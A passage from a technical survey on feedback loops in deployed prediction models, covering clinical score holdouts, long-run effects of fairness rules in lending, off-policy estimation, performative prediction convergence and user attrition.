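A hospital system with four times as many patients needs to hold out only twice as many, so the held-out share falls as the system grows.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare strategies when the risk drifts continuously and the loss from using a score is proportional to its mean squared error. If developers refit the score more often for larger populations and choose the holdout size well, the loss beyond that of a perfectly informed score grows no faster than $N^{2/3}$. With naive updating or no updating, this excess loss grows at least in proportion to $N$.

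The worked example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin makes less likely. In a population of 5 million with about 80,000 pregnancies a year and a refit every five years, $N$ is about 400,000. One estimation method gives a best holdout size of 10,271 women (2.6% of $N$, 90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438) and an expected 8,172 cases of pre-eclampsia over the five years. A more flexible method gives 13,313 women and 8,164 cases, so the total hardly depends on the exact holdout size. These numbers come from published totals and synthetic data because the original records are not public.

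Women held out from the score are more likely to develop pre-eclampsia. The paper prints two values for the rate without the score, 0.022 and 0.0235, which imply roughly 16 or 32 additional cases among the 10,271 women held out. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes random withholding as a perpetual or recurring trial, and warns that it becomes harder to justify once the tool is part of standard care. Withholding other tools could do much more harm. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* cites preliminary, not yet peer-reviewed results from a cluster-randomised trial of CONCERN, an early-warning system that draws on nurses' records. The trial found 35.6% lower mortality and 11.2% shorter stays. If an effect of that size held up, few hospitals could defend switching the system off for randomly chosen patients.

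Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that a holdout set confines the harm of inaccurate prediction to a few patients, whereas every alternative they consider spreads it over the whole population. They accept that the method cannot be used in settings where every patient must receive a score, and they find it easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay. Their formula partly accounts for the objection, since a larger benefit from the score increases $k_1-c$ and shrinks the holdout set. But their argument is about total harm, and it does not justify denying a particular patient a proven benefit at random. The argument is more persuasive for an ageing score, when drift has made it uncertain whether patients with a score still do better than patients without one.

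Other designs avoid withholding the score, or get more out of a small control group. Liley and colleagues suggest measuring covariates again in February, after the interventions, or prescribing exactly what doctors must do at each score, so that $g^a$ is known. The second option reduces doctors' discretion and may bring the score under medical device regulation. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) proposes an unbiased way to evaluate a model using both arms of a randomised trial, whereas the standard method discards the treated patients. It also notes that a hospital can pause the intervention temporarily, holding out a period instead of a group of people. Reweighting ordinary records by the probability of treatment does not work when a threshold decides who gets treated, because positivity fails, as it did with the bank's cutoff.

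A threshold lets researchers compare patients just above it with patients just below it, a method called regression discontinuity design. Updating the score complicates this comparison, because one patient's outcome can alter the model used to decide a later patient's treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact* (2025) addresses scores that change while in use, and tests its approach in simulations built around a cardiovascular risk model. The comparison estimates the effect of treatment near the threshold, but not the untreated risk of patients far above it, which is needed to fit the next score.

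## Loan decisions judged after one step and after many

In the hospital recursion, each year's patients were new, but a bank sees many of its applicants again after its earlier decisions have changed their credit scores. An analyst's judgment of a lending rule can therefore depend on how many rounds of decisions the analyst follows. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses the one-round lending model introduced earlier to examine whether rules meant to protect a disadvantaged group help that group.

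### One round of lending as a graph

Creager and colleagues draw the model with five main variables. Group membership $A$ influences the credit score $X$. The bank's decision $T$ depends on the score, and also on the group if the bank sets a separate threshold for each. $Y$ is 1 if the applicant would repay a loan, and depends on $X$ and $A$. The changed score $\tilde X$ depends on the old score, the decision and repayment:

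$$\tilde X=\begin{cases}X+c_+ & \text{if } T=1,\ Y=1\\ X+c_- & \text{if } T=1,\ Y=0\\ X & \text{if } T=0.\end{cases}$$

There is no arrow from $T$ to $Y$ because $Y$ stands for what the applicant would do with a loan, whether or not the bank makes one. The decision only determines whether anyone observes $Y$.

Let $\rho(x)$ be the probability that an applicant with score $x$ repays. A borrower's score then changes on average by $\Delta(x)=c_+\rho(x)+c_-(1-\rho(x))$, and the bank's average profit is $u(x)=u_+\rho(x)+u_-(1-\rho(x))$. The mean score of group $j$ changes by

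$$\Delta\mu_j=\sum_x \pi_j(x)\,\tau_j(x)\,\Delta(x),$$

where $\pi_j(x)$ is the share of the group with score $x$ and $\tau_j(x)$ is the share of those applicants whom the bank approves.

Liu and colleagues add 75 points to a borrower's credit score for a repayment and subtract 150 for a default in their simulations, so the score rises on average if the repayment probability $\rho$ is above 2/3. A bank that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment breaks even at $\rho=0.8$.

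### What each lending rule does to the mean score

A bank that only wants profit lends to everyone above its break-even point. With these numbers, every borrower gains points on average, so the bank cannot lower a group's mean score. Liu and colleagues prove this for any bank whose break-even point is higher than the borrower's. A bank that lost only as much on a default as it earned on a repayment would break even at 0.5 and lend to some people who lose points on average. The stricter bank still refuses applicants with $\rho$ between 2/3 and 0.8, even though they would gain points on average from a loan.

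Liu and colleagues plot the change in a group's mean score against the share of the group that gets loans. This outcome curve rises while the bank adds applicants who gain on average, peaks when the marginal applicant has $\rho=2/3$, and then falls, possibly below zero. They call a negative change "active harm" and a change smaller than the one under profit maximisation "relative harm".

Demographic parity requires the bank to approve the same share of both groups. A bank that maximises profit under this rule approves applicants until its loss on the marginal applicant from the disadvantaged group balances its profit on the marginal applicant from the other group, each weighted by group size. In the paper's simulations, the disadvantaged group makes up 18% of the population and the other group 82%. If the marginal applicant in the larger group repays with probability 0.84, the bank earns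 0.2 units on that loan and will accept a loss of $0.2\times 82/18\approx0.91$ units on the marginal applicant in the smaller group. That applicant repays with a probability of only about 0.62 and loses 11 points on average. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the more unsuitable loans the bank is willing to make to it.

Equal opportunity requires the bank to approve the same share of would-be repayers in each group, a share known as the true positive rate. It can also lead to too much lending, and it can fail in another way if scores in the disadvantaged group vary widely. A profit-maximising bank may then already approve a larger share of would-be repayers in that group than in the other, even while approving fewer of its members overall, so equalising the rates makes the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group. Liu and colleagues found settings in which parity helps and equal opportunity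 harms, and settings with the opposite result.

They applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with separate distributions for Black and white people. When a default cost the bank four times what a repayment earned, parity lowered the Black group's mean score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects to each other, and neither lowered it. When a default cost ten times as much as a repayment earned, none of the three rules lowered it. The score distributions are real, but the 75-point rise after a repayment and the 150-point fall after a default are assumptions, and nobody followed the borrowers afterwards.

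Measurement error strengthens the case for fairness rules. If the bank underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, it lends that group too little, so a rule that increases lending is more likely to help. Liu and colleagues also propose dropping the comparison between groups and choosing the threshold that most raises the disadvantaged group's mean score, within a limit on lost profit. This requires a good estimate of $\Delta(x)$.

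### Repeating the round

When the model runs for many steps, each step's $\tilde X$ becomes the next step's $X$, and group membership still has an arrow into every decision and every repayment.

*Fairness is not Static* (D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) simulates lending over many steps with software called ML-fairness-gym. Applicants can return after repaying or defaulting, and the bank learns its thresholds from the loans it has made. In one lending demonstration for the software, which runs for 5,000 steps, the bank lends to everyone for the first 200 steps, then uses the results to find the most accurate threshold.

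Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, reports that equal opportunity at every step did not produce equal opportunity over the whole simulation. For example, suppose that in each of two groups a bank approves 50% of the applicants who would repay in year 1 and 90% in year 2. Group A has 100 such applicants in year 1 and 300 in year 2, while group B has 300 and then 100. Over both years, the bank approves 320 of 400 in group A (80%) and 240 of 400 in group B (60%). This is an instance of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because the groups change size or composition between steps.

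Creager and colleagues tested how modelling errors build up when a bank applies equal opportunity repeatedly. In one version, the bank computed its thresholds from repayment rates for the whole population instead of separate rates for each group. In the other, the simulation also used the pooled rates to decide who repaid. Both versions changed the bank's profit little but affected the groups' score changes more, especially when the error extended to who repaid. A model that forecasts profit reliably may therefore still forecast borrowers' score changes poorly.

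The guarantee that profit maximisation does not lower the mean score can also fail after enough rounds, because in the one-round model scores have a maximum and a refused applicant's score never changes. Suppose everyone starts at 700 and the maximum is 850. Applicants repay with probability 0.85 at a score of 700, 0.90 at 775 and 0.95 at 850, and the bank refuses anyone below 700. The same changes of 75 and 150 points give the following results.

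| Rounds completed | Mean score | Share still eligible for a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 100% |
| 1 | 741 | 85% |
| 2 | 786 | 77% |
| 10 | 764 | 71% |
| 50 | 698 | 46% |
| 100 | 647 | 26% |

Borrowers at 850 gain no points by repaying but still lose 150 if they default. Anyone who falls below 700 can never return, so everyone eventually ends up below 700. The mean score falls slowly. In the credit data, people are labelled defaulters only after being followed for at least 18 months, and at that pace 50 rounds would take 75 years. Exclusion happens much sooner, with 29% of applicants permanently refused after ten rounds. Real scores can recover as old defaults age, so the example is most useful as a warning about assuming a frozen score, which has little effect over one round but determines the outcome over many.

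Other dynamics reverse the ranking of the rules. In the model of *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), lenders who maximise returns separately for each group can drive the groups' mean scores apart, depending on where they start. Under the paper's assumptions about how loans affect the population, an equal-treatment constraint makes the groups converge. A rule that does harm in the first round could therefore reduce inequality later. But researchers quoted in VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms* found in 2020 that the same constraint can have opposite long-run effects in different settings.

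The claim that fairness rules can do harm still holds over many rounds, since a loss in the first round remains a loss whatever happens later. However, we can't infer how the rules rank over many rounds from their first-round effects without further assumptions about how people's circumstances change.

### What later work revises

In *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning*, Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) survey the research that grew out of these early models. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use the model of Liu and colleagues to test whether a fairer rule can also be better for the bank. They give fairness a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and find the best thresholds for each weight on the original population. They then apply each rule again to the population it produced.

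Suppose a repayment earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 5, so that the bank breaks even on a loan at a repayment probability of 5/6. If the borrower repays and this raises the probability to 0.9, the next loan earns $0.9-0.5=0.4$ units on average. If the borrower defaults, the bank refuses the next application and loses nothing more. A first loan at the break-even point therefore gives the bank the option of a second loan, worth $5/6\times0.4\approx0.33$ units on average, so the bank can profit from lending to applicants slightly below that point.

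Valdrighi and colleagues simulated 500,000 applicants, using the same source of credit data. A default lowered the score by 150 points and a refusal lowered it by 50, whereas refusals had no effect in the original model. They measured fairness by the refusal rate of the worse-off group. When a repayment added 37.5, 75 or 150 points, for every fairness weight below about 0.09, 0.19 or 0.27 respectively, some higher weight was better for the bank or the worse-off group and no worse for the other. At those three weights, the threshold for Black applicants fell from about 655 to about 620, 580 and 550, while the threshold for white applicants stayed the same.

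The result depends on the definition of fairness. Minimising the gap between the groups' refusal rates also leads the bank to refuse more white applicants. They are the majority, and in the simulation the profit lost on them outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants, so the bank did best by ignoring fairness.

How the bank measures success also matters. In one test, scores could fall after a default but never rise. As the bank lent more to Black applicants, more of them defaulted and became less creditworthy. The bank's accuracy still improved, because it was now right to refuse them. A bank that counted only profits and losses on its loans did not see this improvement.

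The 2026 paper thus weakens the idea that fairness must cost the lender something, but supports the earlier warning that a better metric can hide harm to borrowers. It covers only one change in the population and leaves repeated rounds to future work. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* simulates another misleading result, in which a lending rule appears to become fairer because disadvantaged applicants stop applying. The next section covers applicants who leave and those who change their features in response to the model.

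### Simulating with the graph, and estimating from records

One of the two ways Creager and colleagues use the graph is as a simulator, which requires known mechanisms. They replace one function, draw new values for everything downstream, and compare the results. They use this to study a credit bureau that raises every score below 600 to 600. (The paper prints the new rule as $\min(X,600)$, but its description and results correspond to $\max(X,600)$.) More applicants from the disadvantaged group then qualify for loans. If the bank's threshold for that group is below 600, however, the group's average outcome worsens, because the bank lends to people who look creditworthy but are unlikely to repay. Demographic parity is more sensitive to the bureau's change than equal opportunity because it produces more of these loans.

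A bank rarely knows the repayment function, but it can use the graph to guide off-policy estimation, which uses records made under an old rule to predict the results of a new one. In the lending graph, score and group are the only common causes of the decision and repayment, so comparing people with the same score and group removes the confounding.

The simplest method fits a regression $f(X,A)$ for the bank's profit and applies it to everyone whom the new rule would approve. Creager and colleagues compare it with a doubly robust estimator, which corrects the regression using the recorded results. For $n$ applicants it is

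$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(X_i,A_i)+\frac{C_i}{p_i}\big(u_i-f(X_i,A_i)\big)\right].$$

Here $u_i$ is the recorded profit, $C_i$ is 1 if the old decision matches the one the new rule would have made and 0 otherwise, and $p_i$ is the probability of a match given the applicant's score and group. If matches are rare for some kind of applicant, each match gets a large weight. The estimate is correct on average if either the regression or the matching probability is right.

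Creager and colleagues generated 13 data sets of 10,000 applicants each and used 11 for fitting, one for choosing thresholds and one for the final test. The old rule used a threshold of 620 for both groups, with a random 10% of decisions reversed. Without this randomness, positivity would fail, as it does with any sharp cutoff. The same problem arises with simulated income scores.

The doubly robust estimator had lower error for both groups across the range of thresholds. The plain regression did especially badly at low thresholds, where the old rule had made few loans. The researchers then searched for the pair of thresholds with the best estimated balance of profit and equal opportunity, and the doubly robust estimates led to better choices on the test data. Since the data came from the same graph that justified the estimator, the experiment shows the benefit of using a correct graph but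 not whether this graph is correct for a real bank.

### How many rounds to draw

The horizon must reach the date of the outcome being studied. An analyst needs three copies of the lending graph to find how today's decision affects the loan after next. Later copies make no difference because nothing in them can affect an earlier outcome.

The horizon must also be long enough to include the slowest relevant path from decision to outcome. Suppose a bank refits its model every quarter but waits 18 months to find out who has defaulted. Loans made in quarter 1 cannot affect the training data until quarter 7. An analyst who drew just four quarters would find that lending decisions have no effect on later models, but only because the graph ends too early.

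Liu and colleagues give a practical reason to stop after one round. The designer of a system usually knows when somebody will evaluate and possibly redesign it, and over longer periods changes in the economy may matter more than the lending rule. This is a good reason to use a short horizon for the next review, though it leaves open what happens to borrowers after that.

Errors in the mechanisms also limit how far ahead a simulation is useful. Total variation distance measures the error as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose that, from every possible state, the model's distribution for the next round is within $\eta$ of the true one. Now run the true process and the model side by side from the same start. As long as they have agreed so far, one can couple their random draws so that they agree in the next round with probability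 at least $1-\eta$. The probability that they differ at any point in $T$ rounds is therefore at most

$$1-(1-\eta)^T\le T\eta.$$

An error of 0.02 per round can grow to up to 0.2 after ten rounds. On a score scale from 300 to 850, which spans 550 points, the possible error in the mean grows from 11 points to 110, more than any gain in the table above.

The actual error comes close to this limit when mistakes are permanent. Suppose 2% of the remaining borrowers permanently lose access to credit in each round and the model omits this. After ten rounds, the model has failed to count the exclusion of 18.3% of the original borrowers. The error grows less if the effects of earlier rounds fade. If each round halves any difference between the two distributions, the error in a single round's distribution stays below $2\eta$, or 0.04, however long the simulation runs. The bound also holds only if the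 model is accurate at every state, including scores that were rare in the old records and become common under the new rule.

Reweighting old records avoids simulating the mechanisms, but it becomes unreliable much faster as rounds are added. Each round's weight is the probability of the recorded decision under the new rule divided by its probability under the old one. To judge the new rule over several rounds, an analyst multiplies these weights. The weights average 1, so their second moment, the average of their squares, measures how much they vary. If each round's weight has second moment $m$ regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, their product after $T$ rounds has second moment $m^T$.

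Suppose the old rule approved two thirds of applicants at random and the new rule approves everyone. Each approval gets a weight of 1.5 and each refusal a weight of 0, so the second moment is $\tfrac23\times1.5^2=1.5$. After ten rounds it is $1.5^{10}\approx58$. Of 10,000 applicants with complete histories, only about 173 were approved every time. The estimate uses only these applicants, each with a weight of about 58.

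Usable records would run out even sooner in Creager and colleagues' experiment. Where the new rule disagrees with the old threshold, only one record in ten matches the new rule. For an applicant on whom the rules disagree three times in a row, only one history in a thousand would match. If parameter tying holds, the bank can instead pool the records from all rounds to estimate the mechanisms of a single round, and simulate forward from there. This uses far more of the data, but any error in the estimated mechanisms can grow with each simulated round.

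## Populations that remember earlier models: loan applicants and departing users

In the lending simulations, credit scores changed because people repaid or defaulted. Applicants can also change their own records once they learn what raises their score under a bank's model, for instance by closing a credit line before they apply. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this behaviour in their 2020 paper on performative prediction, and proved conditions under which retraining still converges. In their theory, people respond only to the current model. If people also respond to earlier models, or leave because of them, the unrolled graph needs a population state and often many more steps.

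### Retraining when nobody remembers

Perdomo and colleagues call the cycle of deploying and refitting repeated risk minimisation. They measure how strongly the distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ reacts to the model by a number $\varepsilon$ such that, for any two models,

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert.$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

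The loss function matters too. It is $\beta$-smooth if moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$. It is $\gamma$-strongly convex if it curves upwards at least as fast as a parabola with curvature $\gamma$, which makes the best fit unique and keeps it from moving far when the data shift a little. Take two models a distance $r$ apart. The data they bring about are at most $\varepsilon r$ apart, and the best fits to those data are at most $(\beta/\gamma)\,\varepsilon r$ apart. Each refit therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable point $\theta_{PS}$, and

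$$\lVert\theta_t-\theta_{PS}\rVert\le\left(\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{t}\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert.$$

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. Suppose the loss is $y\theta$, which is linear in $\theta$ and so not strongly convex, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and 1 and every outcome equal to $\varepsilon\theta$. An analyst who starts at 0.01 sees slightly positive outcomes and moves to $-1$, then sees negative outcomes and moves to 1. The analyst keeps alternating between $-1$ and 1 forever, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

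The credit simulation used a public data set of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, and fitted a logistic regression to ten features. Applicants could change three of these: how much of their credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real estate loans. Each applicant shifted these features by $-\varepsilon$ times the model's weights on them, so a larger $\varepsilon$ means that records are easier to change. The shifts did not affect whether the applicant would default. Retraining converged within a few refits for small $\varepsilon$ and diverged for large $\varepsilon$.

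Of the values they tried, only $\varepsilon=0.01$ satisfied the theorem's condition. Their settings give $\gamma=1000/18{,}357\approx0.054$ and $\beta\ge2$, so the guarantee can hold only for $\varepsilon$ below about 0.027. In a later version of the simulation, described below, retraining converged even at $\varepsilon=25$. The theorem covers the worst case, so a bank that relied on it alone would expect retraining to stop converging at far too small a value of $\varepsilon$.

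### The distribution map as a graph without population state

Perdomo and colleagues note that readers familiar with causality can think of $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ as the result of an intervention on the parameters. In the notation of the template,

$$\mathcal{D}(\theta)=P\big(X_t,Y_t\mid do(\theta_t=\theta)\big)\quad\text{for every } t \text{ and every earlier sequence of models.}$$

Without its arrows into $S_{t+1}$, the template describes a population that has no memory of earlier models. Once an analyst knows $\theta_t$, earlier models provide no further information about step $t$, so a single copy of the graph is enough to compute later steps. A company can check this by deploying the same model twice and comparing the data. If the data differ by more than sampling noise, either earlier models still affect the population or something outside the loop has changed.

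*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) uses the same notation but adds a variable for whether anyone uses the model. The distribution map has no entry for "no model", so it cannot represent the effect of deployment itself, which a hospital can measure with holdout patients.

### Adding memory

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replace the distribution map with a transition map,

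$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t),$$

where $d_t$ is the distribution of features and outcomes at step $t$. The same model can now produce different data depending on what came before. In the graph, last step's population affects this step's population directly, and also through the model that the bank fitted to it.

Having two routes can make convergence harder. Brown and colleagues assume that a change in either $d_{t-1}$ or $\theta_t$ alters $d_t$ by at most $\varepsilon$ times its size, and prove that retraining converges if $\varepsilon(1+\beta/\gamma)<1$. With $\beta=\gamma$, as for squared error, the limit on $\varepsilon$ falls from 1 to 1/2. The stricter limit is necessary in an example where every outcome equals $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$, with $d$ the outcome at the previous step. Retraining sets $\theta$ to $d$, so each change in the model is $2\varepsilon$ times the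 one before. At $\varepsilon=0.6$ the changes grow by 20% a step, whereas without the $\varepsilon d$ term they would shrink by 40%.

Other kinds of memory only slow retraining down. In one of the paper's examples, a share $\delta$ of the population adapts to the current model at each step and the rest stays as it was:

$$\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta)=(1-\delta)\,d+\delta\,\mathcal{D}(\theta).$$

In another example, several groups of equal size hear about new models at different speeds. The fastest group responds to the current model, the next to the previous one, and so on. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, the same condition as without such groups.

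The experiment used three groups, each starting as a copy of the 18,357 people in the credit simulation. One bank refitted its model at every step, and another waited three steps between refits so that every group could catch up. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\varepsilon=25$, the bank that waited needed fewer refits, but the bank that refitted at every step needed fewer steps overall. Accuracy became high long before the model stopped changing. At $\varepsilon=25$, over the first ten steps, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest when the bank refitted at every step, and 2.09% more when it waited. The groups' rates of favourable predictions later converged.

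### How many steps are enough

Suppose the model is a single number $\theta$, the loss is squared error, and every outcome equals $1+\varepsilon\theta$. The best fit is the average outcome, so

$$\theta_{t+1}=1+\varepsilon\theta_t.$$

Perdomo and colleagues use this example to show that retraining has no stable point at $\varepsilon=1$ and diverges to infinity when $\varepsilon>1$. Below 1, the stable point is $1/(1-\varepsilon)$, and a model that starts at $\theta_0=0$ is $\varepsilon^t$ times its original distance from that point after $t$ steps. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, the sequence 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, ... approaches 2 and is within 1% of it after 7 steps. At $\varepsilon=0.9$, the stable point is 10, and getting within 1% takes 44 steps.

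Now let only a fifth of the population adapt at each step, with $\varepsilon=0.5$. The average outcome $m_t$ follows

$$m_t=0.8\,m_{t-1}+0.2\,(1+0.5\,\theta_t)=0.2+0.9\,m_{t-1},$$

because retraining sets $\theta_t=m_{t-1}$. The stable point is still 2, but the remaining distance now shrinks by only 10% a step, and reaching 1% again takes 44 steps.

| Feedback $\varepsilon$ | Who adapts at each step | Stable point | Steps to within 1% |
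|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Everybody | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | Three groups, responding to the current model and the two before it | 2 | 14 |
| 0.5 | A fifth of the population | 2 | 44 |
| 0.9 | Everybody | 10 | 44 |
| 0.9 | A fifth of the population | 10 | 228 |

(The row with three groups assumes that the models before step 0 were also 0. A bank that waited for all three groups would need 7 refits and 21 steps, which reproduces the trade-off in the experiment.)

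A general rule follows from treating the two routes separately. Let $a$ be the share of any difference between two populations that survives one step when both face the same model, and let $b$ be the population's sensitivity to the model. A difference between two populations reaches the next step directly, multiplied by $a$, and through the refitted models, multiplied by $b\beta/\gamma$. The distance from the stable state therefore shrinks each step by at least the factor

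$$q=a+\frac{b\beta}{\gamma}.$$

If $q<1$, a sufficient horizon for bringing the distance down to a share $r$ of its starting value is

$$H\ge\frac{\ln(1/r)}{\ln(1/q)}.$$

Setting $a=0$ gives the condition of Perdomo and colleagues, and setting $a=b=\varepsilon$ gives that of Brown and colleagues. When a fifth of the population adapts, $a=0.8$, $b=0.1$ and $q=0.9$. Using the larger constant for both routes would give $0.8\times2=1.6$, and the theorem would then not guarantee convergence, even though the process does converge.

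For an error of 1%, $4.6/(1-q)$ steps are always enough. In the example, where a share $\delta$ adapts, this bound becomes $4.6/(\delta(1-\varepsilon))$, so halving $\delta$ doubles it.

Companies rarely know $a$ or $b$, but they can measure how much successive models differ. If each change is at most $q$ times the one before, then after a change of size $c$ the model is at most $qc/(1-q)$ from its limit. At $q=0.9$ that is nine times the latest change, so a model that barely changed at its last refit may still be far from its limit. Parameter tying also matters more over a long horizon. With monthly refits, 44 steps take nearly four years, and few lenders could assume that borrowers behave the same way throughout.

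### Users who leave a service that fails them

The horizon rule assumes that retraining approaches a stable point. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studies services such as speech recognition, where retraining can move away from a fair outcome. Users who suffer many errors stop using the service and supplying data, so the next model serves people like them even worse.

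Let $N_{k,t}$ be the expected number of users from group $k$ at step $t$, $R_k(\theta_t)$ the group's average loss under the current model, $\nu$ the share of users who stay at a given loss, and $b_k$ the number of newcomers. Then

$$N_{k,t+1}=N_{k,t}\,\nu\big(R_k(\theta_t)\big)+b_k.$$

At each step, the graph has one node for the parameters and, for every group, a node for its size and another for its average loss. The group sizes determine the mix of the training data, the data determine $\theta_t$, and $\theta_t$ determines each group's loss. That loss and the group's current size determine its size at the next step. The company sees the data but does not know who belongs to which group or how many groups there are, so the size nodes are hidden. People within a group never change in this model, so earlier predictive models affect later populations only by changing the groups' proportions.

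In one of the paper's examples, half of the users have the value $-1$ and half have the value 1, the service predicts a single number for everybody, the loss is squared error, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of users stays at each step. With equal groups, the best prediction is 0, everybody's loss is 1, and 37% of users stay. Newcomers replace the rest, so this state can persist. But if one group becomes slightly larger by chance, the prediction shifts towards it, so its members stay more often and the others leave more often. A small imbalance grows by a factor of $3/e\approx1.10$ at each step, becoming about ten times as large in 24 steps. Eventually one group, determined by chance, supplies almost all the data.

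Hashimoto and colleagues found the same instability in a simulated classification task with two groups of equal size. The classifier began with similarly high accuracy for both groups, but on most runs its accuracy for one group collapsed after about 300 refits. An analyst who unrolled the graph for only 200 steps would have concluded that the classifier was fair.

Their remedy, distributionally robust optimisation, changes only the retraining rule in the graph. It minimises the worst average loss over all distributions within some distance of the observed one, which gives extra weight to people with high losses without needing to know their group. In the simulation, this kept accuracy at about 0.8. In another example, with three groups, ordinary retraining was stable only when one group dominated, whereas the robust rule was stable only when all three were equal. However, the method also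 gives extra weight to corrupted records, which look much like a badly served minority. Hashimoto and colleagues advise against using it for high-stakes fairness decisions such as loans, because the groups it protects may not be the ones that have suffered discrimination.

The paper also tests text autocompletion with people. The researchers used 366,361 tweets to train models on different mixtures of African-American and Standard-American English, and 1,000 crowd workers copied tweets with the help of one of these models. The robust method raised the inferred median satisfaction of the African-American English group from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share willing to continue from 0.7 to 0.85, while the other group did slightly worse. These answers come from one session, and the researchers simulated departures over time from what people said they would do rather than observing users leave.

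### More lags or a hidden state

An unobserved population state makes the observed series appear to have a higher Markov order than the full process, as with the bank that sees scores but not savings. This happens because an earlier model changed people who are still in the population, and no observed variable lies on the path from that model to today's outcome.

How many lags an analyst needs depends on the kind of memory. With three groups responding at different speeds, the average outcome depends on exactly three models, so three lags are enough. When a fifth of the population adapts at each step, the current model has a weight of 0.2, the previous one 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on indefinitely. The latest 21 models carry 99% of the weight. A bank with twelve models on file could not estimate 21 separate effects, but it could replace those effects with one hidden number that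 fades by 20% a step.

If the company observes the average outcome exactly, that average is the state in this example, so one lag is enough. If the measurement is noisy or partial, every older measurement again adds some information.

An arrow in a causal graph from an earlier model to today's outcome can be causal, because it summarizes the model's effect on people, who in turn affect the outcome. An arrow from an earlier recorded outcome may be there only because the record carries information about people's hidden state, in which case editing the record would not change anybody's behaviour. An analyst can use either lag for prediction, but to estimate the effect of an intervention they need the hidden state, or at least lags of the variable on which they would intervene.

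One drawback of a hidden state is that the data may not determine it. In the slow population, outcomes head towards $1+0.5\,\theta$ and a fifth of people adapt at each step. Another population might have no memory and outcomes of $0.2+0.9\,\theta$. Under exact retraining both follow $\theta_{t+1}=0.2+0.9\,\theta_t$, with identical models and identical average outcomes, however long the record. They differ if the company waits until both have settled at 2, then deploys $\theta=0$ and keeps it there. Without memory, the average outcome drops to 0.2 at once. In the slow population it falls to 1.8, then 1.64, and eventually settles at 1.

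Holding the deployed model fixed for a few steps shows whether a population remembers earlier models, because only a population with memory keeps changing after the model stops changing. If a company can run this test, a hidden state seems the better way to represent memory that fades gradually. If it can't, including a few lags of the deployed model in the graph at least makes explicit how far back the memory is assumed to reach.

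### Following the path or solving for the stable point

The stable point is enough to answer some questions. In the example with $\varepsilon=0.5$, it is 2 whether everybody adapts at once, three groups take turns, or a fifth of people adapt at each step. An analyst can therefore find it without measuring how quickly people adapt or specifying a time horizon or starting state. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a company can also check whether its present model is stable by collecting data under that model, refitting, and seeing whether the refit does better.

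Hardt (2026) shows that the company can find the stable point without waiting for convergence. He assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a stable signal, such as an item's quality, and a constant $\varepsilon$ times the deployed prediction. The company can then calculate $\varepsilon$ from the ratio of successive changes across three consecutive models, use it to calculate the stable point, and deploy that. For the slow population, the method gives the correct stable point of 2, but it gives a feedback strength of 0.9 when the model's lasting effect is 0.5. The company would also have to hold the model at 2 while people catch up. Getting within 1% would then take 21 steps instead of 44. If the company refitted straight away, the new model would fall back towards the old data. Hardt notes that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback if the signal or the feedback changes over time.

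Comparing outcomes only at the stable point misses differences that arise before the model settles. In the three-group experiment, the groups did not differ at the stable point, although the slowest group had received fewer favourable predictions in the early steps. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) reports credit-scoring simulations, averaged over 500 runs, in which refitting to a longer window of past data gave a steadier path to roughly the same stable point but could produce larger losses along the way.

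When a loop has several stable points, as with the departing users, solving for them does not determine which one retraining will reach. Some loops never settle, like the clinical scores that alternate between high and low, and others always depend on where they started, like the police patrols in the next section.

A stable model need not be the best one either. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on a feature and on the prediction. Suppose heads has probability $0.5+0.1+0.2\,\theta$ for people with the feature, and the model predicts $0.5+\theta$ for them, with the signs reversed for everybody else. The stable model has $\theta=0.125$ and correctly predicts 62.5%. A model with $\theta\approx0.167$ predicts 66.7% when the true figure is 63.3%, yet its average squared error is slightly lower, at 0.2333 instead of 0.2344, because its exaggerated predictions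 make the outcomes more one-sided and so easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. They compare stable points to echo chambers, since data collected there do not show that a better model exists.

### Strong feedback and outside change

Earlier convergence theorems mostly required the model's influence to be small. Hardt's paper shows that retraining can also settle under strong positive feedback if the analyst adds a penalty $\kappa$ on large predictions. The example becomes

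$$\theta_{t+1}=\frac{1+\varepsilon\theta_t}{1+\kappa},$$

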